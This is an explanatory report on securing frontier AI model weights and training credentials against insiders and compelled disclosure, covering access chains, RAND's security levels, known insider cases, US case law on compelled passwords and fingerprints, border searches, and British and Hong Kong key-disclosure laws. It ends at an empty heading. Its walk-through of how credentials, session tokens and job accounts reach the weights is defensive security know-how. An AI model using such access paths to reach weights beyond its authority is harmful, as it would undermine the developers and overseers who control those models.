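# Protecting frontier AI training credentials and model weights against compelled disclosure and insider access

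## What has to be protected, and who can be made to give it up

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on thousands of specialised chips, producing files of numbers called weights. The CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes weights as billions of parameters, adjusted during training, that represent what the model knows.

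Anyone with a copy of the weights and the chips to run them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens of text (roughly 750 words) with a finished model cost less than half a cent. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief can also strip out the safety training, and the company can't refuse requests or close accounts as it could if the model ran on its own machines.

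Training credentials are the passwords, keys, tokens and certificates that let a person or program use the systems on which a developer trains its models. Someone with the right credentials can copy the weights, including checkpoints (copies saved during training).

Frontier weights take up terabytes, so an engineer can't memorize them or be forced to recite them. RAND points out that the model's architecture, which is far less information, could leave a company in someone's head. A police force or a blackmailer can still make an engineer provide access to the weights, and that access runs through a chain of machines.

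### From the laptop to the weights

Suppose the engineer wants to check on a training run from her laptop. She logs in to the company's identity service with a password, then confirms the login with a second item, often a small hardware key that she plugs in and touches. RAND considers this double check, called multifactor authentication, a minimum defense even against amateurs. It says the same of single sign-on, which lets one login open many internal services. Single sign-on makes an account easier to guard and quicker to switch off, but it also makes that one login more valuable to anyone who obtains it.

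The identity service then sends her laptop a session token, a long string of characters that the laptop presents with each later request so that she doesn't have to log in again. Until the token expires, anyone who takes the unlocked laptop can work under her name without knowing her password, and anyone who copies the token can often do the same from another machine.

The cluster, meaning the chips and their attached storage, comes next. Its access software checks what an engineer's account is allowed to do, such as start a job, read a log or open the folder of checkpoints. In a well-run company, few accounts can read the weights themselves. But programs have accounts too. A training job has to load and save weights when nobody is at a keyboard, so it runs under its own account with its own credential. An engineer who is allowed to change the job's code can sometimes use the job to reach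 files that her own account cannot open.

Stored weights are encrypted, usually in two layers. The storage system encrypts the files with a data key, and a separate key management service encrypts that data key with a master key that stays inside the service. When a job needs the weights, it sends the encrypted data key to the service, which decrypts and returns it if the job's account has permission. This protects the weights if someone steals the disks, but anyone who can use an authorized account can still decrypt them.

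The weights finally reach specialised chips called accelerators, which need them in readable form to compute. An administrator with deep enough control of the machine can ordinarily reach that copy too. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by processing data in a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it in 2024, though RAND judged it not yet ready for production.

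This all assumes that the weights can be reached only through the chain. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as a separate attack route, and Thiergart (2025) said in a conference talk, *Security*, that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops. An attacker could then reach the weights with just the laptop password, without going through the rest of the chain.

### Passwords, tokens, fingerprints and keys

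The items along this chain differ in where they reside, and much of the law and most of the engineering turn on that.

A password is stored in a person's memory. Nobody can take it unless that person says or types it, and they can refuse, forget or lie. Once they reveal it, anyone who learns it can use it until someone changes it.

An officer can take a physical token, such as the hardware key in the example, from the employee's pocket without her saying anything. But the token can only be in one place at a time, she will probably notice that it is gone, and her employer can cancel it.

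Because a fingerprint is part of the body, someone else can press a person's finger to a sensor without her saying anything, and she cannot change the print afterwards. But on most phones and laptops, the print unlocks a key stored on that device and is never sent over the network, so the finger is of little use without the device.

An encryption key is commonly a random 256-bit number, up to 78 decimal digits long. People do not memorise numbers like this, so a machine holds the key and uses it when an authorised account sends a request.

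These differences matter legally because a demand to reveal what is in someone's mind may be treated differently from a demand to hand over an object or provide a fingerprint. They matter for engineering because they determine what a thief can copy, what the company can cancel, and what it can move out of an employee's reach. An official who orders an engineer to surrender "the encryption key" may be asking for something she has never had. She instead has an account that can send requests to the key service, and her employer can suspend that account while she is still being interviewed. A locked phone is different because access may depend only on the owner and the device.

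### Five kinds of pressure

"Insider" usually means a person with authorised access who misuses it, either willingly or under various kinds of pressure. Staff, contractors and suppliers' employees all count.

A court, a police force or a border officer may order an individual employee to unlock a device or disclose information. She personally faces the penalty for refusing, and she may have no company lawyer with her. An order to the company goes to its legal department, and the company can contest it. If the company loses, it can do more to comply than any single engineer could, because it can reset anyone's password, rewrite the access rules and instruct every employee whose approval the system requires.

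A foreign state may not need legal process if it can pressure the person, for example through relatives who live under its authority. States do target individual technology workers. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026) that federal prosecutors unveiled an indictment against a Russian national in November 2026. They allege that he followed instructions to sit in a coffee shop near a Palo Alto company and photograph employees' laptop screens, and that he searched for several employees' home addresses. The company had drawn attention by supplying Ukraine, and the charges concern surveillance rather than stolen weights, but the same methods would work against an AI developer.

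Bribery works on willing people, and some insiders act without any outside prompting. A court sentenced a former Google engineer in September 2026 for taking files on AI infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Loose access controls at suppliers can also let outsiders in. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that outsiders were able to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026 partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor.

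Login checks establish who is requesting access, but not the reason. The login records look the same whether the engineer uses her account because of a court order, a threat to her parent or a bribe. In each case, they show the correct password, the correct hardware key and a request that her account is allowed to make. If the company itself is complying with an order, the entry may carry an administrator's name instead, and it is just as valid.

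Monitoring software can detect some of the difference, such as a request at an odd hour or an unusually large transfer, but it will do worse with an engineer who, under threat, does roughly what she does every day. Preventive design is more promising, because a barrier against one kind of misuse tends to work against several. RAND similarly observes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as insiders. This overlap is limited, because a threatened engineer may welcome a barrier that leaves her unable to comply, while a bribed one will spend months looking for a way around it.

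### RAND's yardstick

People debating how well a developer protects its weights mostly use RAND's terms. RAND researchers interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, in nine categories. These range from guessing passwords and exploiting unpatched software to bugging a room or seizing a site by military force. The "human intelligence" category covers bribes, extortion, placing job candidates, leverage over the organisation, and access that the organisation itself has approved.

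RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and its experts estimated how feasible each route is for each class against an ordinary technology company with basic security. For example, RAND's press summary (2024) gives an amateur a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable state a more than 80 percent chance. RAND based its five security levels on these classes. A measure generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could use the route it blocks, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

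| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that bear on people's access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, single sign-on, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, all keys in a key management system, hardware keys for sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider threat programme |
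| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing, occasional integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except in production use, supervised access for everyone, no back-up route to a lost key |

Protecting against an engineer under pressure therefore requires at least SL3, because SL2 does not cover insiders. If a determined state is behind the pressure, the required level is SL4 or SL5. The Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

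The scale is based on expert judgement, and RAND offers it as guidance rather than a compliance standard. The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some said the low tens at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

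The framework has a more specific gap on compelled disclosure. Most of its analysis of states is about a foreign country trying to take the weights in secret. RAND adds that organisations will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil, but it does not analyse that case in detail, and none of its 38 routes is labelled as a court order. A developer could meet every measure on the list and still have no plan for responding to a demand from its own government.

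The SL5 Task Force is a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. According to its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it brings together developers, government specialists and data-centre operators so that American AI companies could reach the top security level within months of choosing to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the task force's preliminary draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1), in March 2026. The draft is not binding, and it adds requirements for AI developers to the US government's general catalogue of security controls.

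### Has anyone stolen weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears true a year later. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report of 6 December 2026 on the Financial Times investigation, gives no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. Alper, writing for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, says more loosely that few cases are known.

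The looser wording may include leaks, which may or may not be thefts, depending on how the copy got out. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024.

The clean record is weak comfort, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Companies aren't generally expected to publish failed attempts either. That is presumably why Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the US Congress, has written to five AI companies asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to reach their weights, as Alper reports.

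### Where protection should come from

There are four main views on how to stop one person's access from being enough to open or move the weights. One is to split access so that a second authorised person, or several, must also act. Another is to bind keys to hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) extends this approach to the weights themselves, calling it hardware-enforced custody, so that employees hold nothing worth demanding. Specialists in insider risk would rather start with the people, by giving access to very few, vetting them closely and monitoring how they use it. The fourth view is that an engineer cannot be expected to resist a government, so the company and the state must deal with orders on her behalf.

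## When United States law can force a person to reveal a password or key

No general United States statute makes it a crime to refuse to give police a password. Away from the border, an engineer can decline when an officer simply asks for one. Compulsion begins when a court orders her to unlock a device or reveal a password, or when a grand jury, which investigates possible crimes with a prosecutor, subpoenas her. If she still refuses, a judge can jail her for contempt. Her main ground for refusing is the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from compelling people to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case.

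In *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination*, the law professor Orin Kerr (2019) explains that the privilege applies only if a court finds three conditions. The government must be compelling a person to do or say something. What it compels must be testimonial, meaning that it makes her convey a fact by disclosing what is in her mind. The testimony must also be incriminating, meaning that she has reasonable grounds to fear it would be dangerous to her.

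An order backed by the threat of jail is plainly compulsion, so courts have mostly argued about what counts as testimonial. For an engineer who is only a witness, though, the outcome usually depends on whether the disclosure would be incriminating.

### What a person admits by handing something over

Acts, like words, can be testimony. Kerr gives the example of a teacher who asks which students have taken a certain course. A student who raises a hand tells the teacher the same thing as one who says yes.

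The Supreme Court applied this idea to documents in *Fisher v. United States* (1976), where the tax authority wanted papers that a taxpayer's accountant had prepared. By handing them over, the taxpayer would admit that the papers existed, that he had them, and that he believed they were the ones requested. The act-of-production doctrine covers only those admissions, not the contents of the papers, because nobody was forced to write the papers.

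The Court let the government have the papers anyway. The government already knew about them and wasn't relying on the taxpayer's word to prove anything, so his admissions were a "foregone conclusion".

In *Doe v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a man could be made to sign a form allowing banks to release records of any accounts he might have, since his signature did not admit that any account existed. Justice Stevens wrote in dissent that the government may sometimes force a suspect to surrender the key to a strongbox but not to reveal the combination to a wall safe, a comparison lawyers have argued over ever since. The majority accepted the comparison in a footnote but thought the signature was more like the key.

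*United States v. Hubbell* (2000) showed how much an act of production can reveal. Prosecutors gave Webster Hubbell immunity for producing documents, received 13,120 pages in response to a very broad subpoena, and then used them to charge him. The Court ruled against the prosecutors because they had not known that the documents existed and Hubbell had to use his own mind to find and sort them. The justices thought this was closer to telling someone the combination of a safe than to handing over a key.

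### Does the state need to know what is on the device?

None of those cases involved a computer, and lower courts have drawn opposite lessons from them.

In 2012, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, gave strong protection to a suspect who had partly encrypted his hard drives. The investigators' examiner couldn't tell whether the encrypted areas held any files. The court held that decrypting the drives would make the suspect use the contents of his mind. It would treat what he implicitly admitted by decrypting them as a foregone conclusion only if the government could describe with "reasonable particularity" what it expected to find.

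Indiana's highest court took a similar view in *Seo v. State* (2020). A judge had ordered Katelin Seo to unlock her iPhone and held her in contempt when she refused, but suspended the penalty while she appealed, according to Criminal Legal News' *Indiana Supreme Court*. The high court ruled for Seo because unlocking the phone would be an admission that she knew the passcode, that the files on the phone existed and that she possessed them. The state had not shown that it already knew about any particular files.

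In *State v. Valdez* (2023), the Utah Supreme Court reached the same result more directly, because police had asked Alfonso Valdez to tell them his passcode. The state argued that officers already knew the phone was his and could presume that he knew how to open it. The court held that telling an officer a passcode is ordinary spoken testimony, to which the foregone-conclusion exception does not apply. Prosecutors also could not use his silence against him, and Criminal Legal News' *Utah Supreme Court Announces Communication Cellphone Passcode Protected Fifth Amendment* reports that telling a jury about such a refusal violates the privilege.

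Courts in Massachusetts, New Jersey and Illinois ask only whether the state already knows that a person can unlock the device. If it does, she has to unlock it, even if the state doesn't know what is inside. In *Commonwealth v. Jones* (2019), however, the Massachusetts court required prosecutors to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the person knows the password.

The New Jersey Supreme Court (2020) applied this approach to Robert Andrews, a sheriff's officer whom prosecutors accused of tipping off a drug suspect. It held that neither federal nor state law protected the passcodes to his two iPhones. The trial judge had limited the search to the phone and messaging applications, and had arranged to review the codes before the state received them. The Illinois Supreme Court followed in 2023 in *People v. Sneed* (summarised by Justia), a forgery case about two false paychecks. A lower Illinois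 court had gone further, reasoning that people enter their codes by muscle memory, which made a passcode more like a strongbox key, according to Techdirt's *Top Court In Illinois Says Compelling Password Production Isn't A Fifth Amendment*.

If police find a locked phone in a suspect's pocket and nobody doubts that it is hers, a judge in New Jersey can make her unlock it, but a judge in Indiana can do so only if the state can also show what it will find on the phone.

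The Supreme Court has not resolved this disagreement. It declined to hear Andrews's case in 2021. Seventeen states asked it to review the Utah ruling in the Indiana Attorney General's *Brief of Indiana and 16 Other States as Amici Curiae* (2024). The Court declined that case too, according to iDrop News' *Can Police Make You Unlock Your iPhone?*

### Kerr's rule and its critics

Kerr defends the narrower question. He argues that a person who enters a password communicates only that she knows it. For example, he knows the passcode to his sister's phone but not what is on it. If officers present a suspect with the password prompt and can show from other evidence that she knows the password, typing it in tells them nothing new, so she has no privilege to refuse. Evidence that she regularly uses the device will often be enough to show that she knows it.

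Kerr thinks the Eleventh Circuit confused unlocking a box with unlocking it and finding certain papers inside. A suspect who has to find the papers reveals what she knows about them. If she only unlocks the box and officers search it, it doesn't matter whether they know what they will find. A search warrant still has to describe what they are looking for, but that requirement comes from the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

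His rule has limits that would matter to an engineer:

- If three people share a house with one encrypted computer, and the police cannot tell who uses it, each of them can refuse, because entering the password would reveal something the police don't know.
- An order to hand over every file in decrypted form can demand more than a password. Encryption software may hide a section of the disk so well that only the owner knows it is there, and producing its contents would reveal that it exists.
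- The rule concerns entering a password without showing it to the government. Kerr regards revealing a safe's combination as obviously testimonial.

That last distinction also matters in practice, because typing a password at a prompt unlocks one device once and doesn't give officers a password they can reuse.

Courts have not settled how strongly the government must prove that a suspect knows the password. Kerr found one federal judge who required clear and convincing evidence and another who required only that it be more likely than not.

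Critics attack the exception he relies on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Sneed v. Illinois* (2023) that entering a passcode is not an act of production, and that courts have stretched *Fisher* well beyond its original setting. In the ACLU's *Andrews v. State of New Jersey*, Andrews petitions the Supreme Court to limit the exception to business records or overrule *Fisher*. Law Journal Newsletters (2021) objects that an exception for what the government already knows now reaches nearly everyone who owns a mobile phone.

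Ormsbee (2025), in *Opening Pandora's Phone*, would start again from a broader reading of the word "witness", based on text and history. Justices Thomas and Scalia showed interest in that approach in 2000. If "witness" meant anyone who furnishes evidence, the distinction between keys and combinations would lose most of its importance.

Kerr is persuasive about how little a person admits by typing a password. He is less persuasive about why the exception should exist, and he concedes that it has no obvious counterpart when the government asks a direct question. Prosecutors cannot force a suspect to confess just because they can already prove the crime. He answers that, without the exception, people could shield any document by making sure only they could hand it over. That makes sense for papers in a case involving an accountant, but a phone's owner usually sets a passcode to keep out thieves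 rather than to gain a privilege.

### Fingerprints and faces

A fingerprint may be easier for the police to obtain than a password, since courts have long allowed them to take prints and blood samples. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, agreed in *United States v. Payne* (2024), where an officer had used Payne's thumb to open his phone after a traffic stop. The judges wrote that this "required no cognitive exertion" and that the officer could have done it while Payne was unconscious, according to the Missouri Sheriffs' Association's *Appeals court* (2024).

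The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed in *United States v. Brown* (January 2025). It compared a compelled thumbprint to a lie-detector test, as Law360's *DC Circ. Cellphone Ruling Upends Law Enforcement Protocol* explains. By opening the phone on command, the defendant, Schwartz, had told agents that he controlled it, knew how to open it and knew which finger would work. The court sent the case back to decide whether any of his convictions had to be overturned, but a presidential pardon ended the proceedings first, according to Police1.

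A New York appeals court sided with the Washington judges in June 2025, when it reversed the conviction of a man who had put his finger on his phone after officers told him that their warrant required him to unlock it (Ogden 2025, *People v. Manganiello*). Ogden, writing for the court, distinguished the case from that of Payne, who had already told police that the phone was his and where to find it. She did not decide whether the result would be the same if officers pressed a suspect's finger to the sensor themselves.

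The rulings may therefore conflict less than their results suggest. A suspect who has not admitted to owning the phone and must choose which finger to use reveals more than one whose thumb an officer presses to the phone. The Supreme Court declined to review *Payne*, so an engineer in San Francisco who locks her work phone with a fingerprint still has less protection than one in Washington, D.C.

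### An engineer with her employer's credentials

These cases all concern suspects and, mostly, their own devices. An engineer with access to a training cluster is often in a different position.

An employee can't use the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination to withhold a password if she is in no danger of prosecution herself. This may be the case when investigators suspect a colleague or want something her employer holds. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Balsys* (1998) that fear of prosecution abroad doesn't count.

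If answering could incriminate a person, prosecutors can remove that risk by granting her immunity. They promise not to use what she says, or any evidence they derive from it, against her, and a court can then order her to answer. *Hubbell* shows why prosecutors who grant immunity will find it harder to convict the person they are questioning. That matters much less when they are pursuing someone else, or when the government wants the access itself.

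The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, so a company can't invoke it. Nor can a person who holds records on the company's behalf invoke it to avoid producing them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the president and sole shareholder of two corporations, who had to produce the corporations' records even if they incriminated him. An engineer who keeps a list of recovery codes for the cluster, or a file containing one of its private keys, would probably have to hand it over for the same reason.

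A password that exists only in an employee's memory is harder to call a company record. The closest case is *SEC v. Huang*, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, sued two former data analysts at the bank Capital One over insider trading. The bank owned their work phones but let them choose their own passcodes, and it asked employees not to keep records of them. The analysts returned the phones when they left. The bank then gave the phones to the SEC, which couldn't unlock them and demanded the passcodes.

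In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Huang et al*, Kearney (2015), a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania, refused to order the analysts to reveal their phone passcodes. The SEC argued that *Braswell* applied because the analysts held company records. Kearney agreed that they could not block the production of the bank's documents. But the SEC was asking for passcodes, which the bank had neither assigned nor tracked and which only the analysts knew. He treated these as the analysts' personal thoughts, even though the bank owned the phones and any corporate documents on them.

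The SEC then made the foregone-conclusion argument, noting that each analyst had been the only user of the phone. Kearney followed the Eleventh Circuit and rejected this too, because the agency could not show that any document it wanted was on either phone.

This opinion is encouraging for an engineer, but it came from one trial judge and does not bind other courts. A court that accepted Kerr's rule might well have ordered the analysts to type in their codes, since the evidence that they were the sole users would suggest that they knew the codes. The analysts were also facing possible criminal charges, and a colleague who faced no risk of prosecution could not have refused on this ground.

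The result also depended on how the bank managed its passcodes. If the bank had issued the codes or stored copies in a company password vault, the SEC could have asked the bank for them, and the argument that they were personal would have been much weaker. Many of the credentials that open a training cluster are issued or stored by the company in this way. *Huang* protects a password that an engineer has memorized, but that may be the credential her employer can most easily replace.

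The SEC needed the analysts because only their passcodes would open the phones. Investigators who want to use an engineer's cluster account can go to her employer instead. Her refusal to reveal a password matters more if they want something on a device that only she can open, such as a laptop holding a stray copy of the weights.

Leaving the company may change whether she can refuse to produce the records themselves. Kearney noted, without taking sides, that the federal appeals courts covering New York and Pennsylvania have refused to apply *Braswell* to former employees, while the Eleventh Circuit applies it to current and former employees alike. An ex-employee who took training files with her might therefore have a privilege against producing them in some parts of the country but not others.

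### What happens if she refuses

If a judge rejects a person's claim of privilege and they still refuse to reveal the password or key, the judge can hold them in civil contempt and have them fined or jailed until they comply. These sanctions are meant to compel compliance rather than to punish. A person who cannot comply has a defence.

A federal statute limits how long a court can confine a witness for refusing to testify or provide information. The confinement can last only as long as the case or the grand jury's term, and never more than 18 months.

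Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, spent far longer in jail, more than four years. Investigators suspected that his encrypted hard drives held images of child abuse, and a court ordered him to unlock them. Rawls said he couldn't remember the passwords. The judge did not believe him and jailed him in September 2015, although prosecutors had not charged him with a crime. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the contempt finding. The government argued that the 18-month limit did not cover Rawls because he was not a witness, but in February 2020 the same court rejected that argument and ordered his release.

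After the 18-month limit, prosecutors can still charge an engineer with criminal contempt, which is punished with a fixed sentence. State courts also follow their own rules. Even so, Rawls's case shows roughly the most an American federal court can do to make a stubborn witness talk.

### At the border

Officers at an airport or land crossing can look through a traveller's phone or laptop without a court order. The Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant for such a search, but courts have long made an exception at the border.

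*Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) directive in force since 1 January 2026, sets out how officers may search the devices of people entering or leaving the country. Officers need no suspicion for a "basic" search, in which they examine what is on the device. An "advanced" search, in which they connect equipment to copy or analyse the contents, requires a senior official's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a violation or a national security concern.

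The directive obliges travellers to present their devices and the information on them for inspection, which may mean unlocking a device and giving officers the passcode, according to BGR's *5 New Devices CBP Can Search When Entering The US*. If a traveller doesn't provide the passcode, officers may use outside equipment to get past it. CBP counts this as part of a basic search if officers don't go on to copy or analyse the data.

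An AI engineer has reason to take border searches seriously because the offences that US Customs and Border Protection hopes to detect include theft of proprietary information and breaches of export controls. Its officers can read business information, although they must treat it as confidential.

One rule in the directive does help her employer, because it bars officers from intentionally using a device to reach information stored only elsewhere. Officers should also disconnect the device from the network before they search it. The search therefore excludes weights stored only on a company server, but it covers any she has saved to the laptop. It also covers a session token or private key stored on the disk, which officers could copy in an advanced search. CBP describes the directive's limits as policy that goes beyond what the law requires, so it could presumably relax some of them without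 waiting for a court.

Courts agree more about these searches than about passwords. Six federal appeals courts never require a warrant to search a phone at the border, according to the petition in *Anibowei v. Blanche* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to require one. The Fourth Circuit sometimes requires a warrant for a forensic search, the kind CBP calls advanced. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes Silicon Valley, allows warrantless searches only for digital contraband. CBP's directive lists illegally transferred export-controlled information as an example of such contraband, so even the Ninth Circuit's rule might not help an engineer whom officers suspect of carrying weights abroad.

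The Fourth Circuit held in 2026 that border agents need no suspicion to search a phone by hand. Cope and Castillo (2026) criticise the ruling in *The Fourth Circuit Says Border Agents Can Search Your Phone By Hand*, written for the EFF. On 17 September 2026 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled the same way in *United States v. Alisigwe*. It left open whether forensic searches require more justification, according to Mondaq's *Can They Search My Phone At The Airport?*.

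Laperruque (2026), in *Circuit Court Ruling on Border Searches Deals Serious Blow to Privacy Rights*, objects that a rule for ships and suitcases makes little sense for phones, where the risk of smuggling is low and the loss of privacy is severe. The argument is good for most travellers but weaker for someone whose laptop might hold a valuable file that the government does not want to leave the country.

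Tricking the officers can lead to prosecution. When Samuel Tunick returned from a holiday in January 2025, he apparently gave agents a code that erased his phone instead of unlocking it. Prosecutors charged him 11 months later with destroying property to prevent its seizure, according to Reason's *Border Agents Can Lie to Search Your Phone* (2026). His lawyers say the agents violated his Fifth Amendment rights when they obtained the code.

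Erasing a device before the journey is different, because a traveller can argue that she had no particular search in mind. Doing so is safer for an American citizen than for a foreign engineer, whom CBP could turn away for arriving with an empty phone.

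## Key-disclosure laws outside the United States

Britain, France and Hong Kong have key-disclosure laws, under which an engineer who withholds a password, key or decrypted data from the authorities may commit a crime. Unlike someone jailed for civil contempt in the United States, a person convicted under these laws serves a fixed sentence and can't end it by complying. The laws often cover people who aren't suspected of anything, and an employee with access to a training cluster will usually be one of them.

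### How a British notice works

Part III of the UK's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* lets officials serve a "section 49 notice", a disclosure demand covering particular data that nobody can readily open or read without a key. Officials must have lawfully obtained the data or be likely to do so, so a notice alone does not let them log in to a company's cluster.

The official must also have reasonable grounds to believe that:

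- the person has the key;
- disclosure is necessary for a purpose such as national security or detecting crime;
- the demand is proportionate;
- there is no other reasonably practicable way to get the data in readable form.

A "key" can be almost anything that helps to open the data. The Home Office's code of practice, *Investigation of Protected Electronic Information* (2018), includes chip cards, fingerprint data and passwords held only in someone's memory. The distinction between objects and the contents of the mind, a major issue in American courts, makes little difference in the UK.

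A judge can approve any notice, but officials don't always need a judge's approval. If the police seized the data under a judge's warrant, permission comes from that warrant or from a judge afterwards. If they seized it lawfully without a warrant, an officer ranked superintendent or above can approve the notice. A government minister can approve notices for data that the intelligence services hold. In every case, investigators first need written advice from the National Technical Assistance Centre, a government unit that specialises in decryption, or from another approved body.

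### Readable data or the key itself

A person who has both the data and the means to decrypt it normally has to hand over only a readable copy. She may give the key instead, and if several keys would work, she chooses which. This matters to an AI developer because a master key might expose every model the company stores, rather than just the one file in a readable copy.

The recipient of a notice must hand over the key itself if she holds it but doesn't have the data. Officials can also demand the key through a special direction, which for the police requires a chief officer's permission. Under section 51 of the Act, the chief officer must believe that accepting anything less than the key would defeat the purpose of the notice. The chief officer must also consider what else the key would open and how the direction might harm the recipient's business, and must report the direction to the Investigatory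 Powers Commissioner, who oversees these powers. The Home Office expects officials to use such directions mainly against suspects who won't decrypt their own data.

The Act still applies when a key is divided among several people. The code of practice allows investigators to serve notices on enough holders to open the data together, or on one holder who agrees to ask the others for help.

The Act exempts keys used only for electronic signatures. Many hardware login keys work by signing a random message from the server, so an engineer might argue that hers is exempt. The police could answer that she also uses it to access data.

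### Which employee receives the notice

British law gives ordinary employees some protection from being the first to receive a key-disclosure notice. If several people in a company have a key, the notice must go to a senior officer, such as a director or manager, if there is one officials can practicably serve. The law also treats a company as possessing any key held by anyone under its control. An investigator who wants a key to training data should therefore normally approach someone like the legal director. The Home Office says officials should rarely serve a company without consulting it first.

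Officials can bypass this rule in special circumstances, for example if the director is a suspect. The rule doesn't protect an engineer who is ordered to disclose the passcode to her own phone. Britain has separate powers to serve notices on companies about their services.

### Secrecy and punishment

A notice can require the recipient, and anyone else who learns of it, to keep it secret. Officials can include this requirement only if the police, the tax authority or certain other agencies hold the data or are likely to, and if there is good reason for secrecy, such as protecting an investigation. Anyone who breaks the secrecy requirement faces up to five years in prison.

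The engineer can still consult a lawyer, but she may be unable to warn her employer's security team. The code of practice allows her to revoke a key after disclosing it, as long as she doesn't reveal why. If the key is a login credential, the police can then no longer use it to log in. Revoking an encryption key helps less, because the old key still decrypts any copy of the data that the police already have.

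Knowingly failing to comply with a notice carries up to two years in prison, or five if the grounds for the notice include national security or certain child abuse offences. A notice about frontier model weights could well cite national security.

The Act deals with forgotten passwords through the burden of proof. If prosecutors show that a defendant once had the key, the court presumes that she still has it. If she produces enough evidence to put that in doubt, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she still had it. In the United States, Francis Rawls went to jail without a criminal trial on whether he still had the key.

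### Hong Kong's rules of March 2026

On 23 March 2026 Hong Kong's police gained a similar power for investigations into offences endangering national security. They could already search devices and try to decrypt them in these cases, but withholding a password was not obstruction, according to Arab News' *New Hong Kong rules force people to give up passwords* (2026). The Chief Executive, who heads the city's government, made the rules with its national security committee, and they took effect without a legislative vote.

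The text appears in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2026 Implementation Rules for Amending the Implementation Rules for Article 43* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers. It lets an officer demand a password or other decryption method, along with other reasonable and necessary help, from a "specified person". This can be:

- a suspect under investigation for the offence;
- anyone who owns, possesses or controls the device;
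- anyone with authorised access to it;
- anyone who is using it or has used it;
- anyone who knows the password or decryption method.

For anyone other than the suspect, the officer only has to reasonably believe that the person fits one of these descriptions. An engineer could therefore receive a demand because she once used a colleague's laptop, and an administrator could receive one because he keeps the recovery codes for staff machines.

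Refusing carries up to one year in prison and a fine of HK$100,000 (about US$12,800). Knowingly or recklessly giving false or misleading information carries up to three years in prison and a fine of HK$500,000. Giving a decoy password therefore risks a longer sentence than refusing.

Under Hong Kong's rules, a duty of confidence to an employer does not excuse a refusal to disclose a password. The rules override any obligation of secrecy "imposed by statute or otherwise", which would include a confidentiality clause in an employment contract. JURIST's *Hong Kong amends security law to allow police to demand phone passwords* (2026) says that doctors and lawyers may have to comply too. A person can still ask a court to protect confidential legal advice, but must meet strict deadlines and supply any password needed to examine the material.

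A person also can't lawfully refuse to give the password because she fears incriminating herself. If she objects on that ground before giving it, prosecutors generally can't use the fact that she gave it as evidence against her, but they can use whatever the police find on the device.

A defendant has a defence if she had a "reasonable excuse", which the rules don't define. Once she produces some evidence of one, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Someone who never knew the password would have an obvious case, and an engineer whose employer had already replaced the password presumably would too.

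The words "accessible by means of the equipment" may be the most worrying for a developer. Under them, Hong Kong police can search, decrypt and copy material that they reach through a device, as well as material stored on it, if they reasonably believe it is evidence. The US border directive, by contrast, rules out deliberate remote searches. If an engineer's laptop still has a live session with the training cluster, Hong Kong police could try to use that session to search the cluster, and how far they got would depend on what her account can access.

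Schneier (2026), in *Hong Kong Police Can Force You to Reveal Your Encryption Keys*, relays a US consulate warning about the new rules and notes that they apply even to passengers changing planes. A magistrate can also order a suspect to surrender their passport and stay in Hong Kong for six months, and can extend the order more than once.

### Do the Hong Kong police need a warrant?

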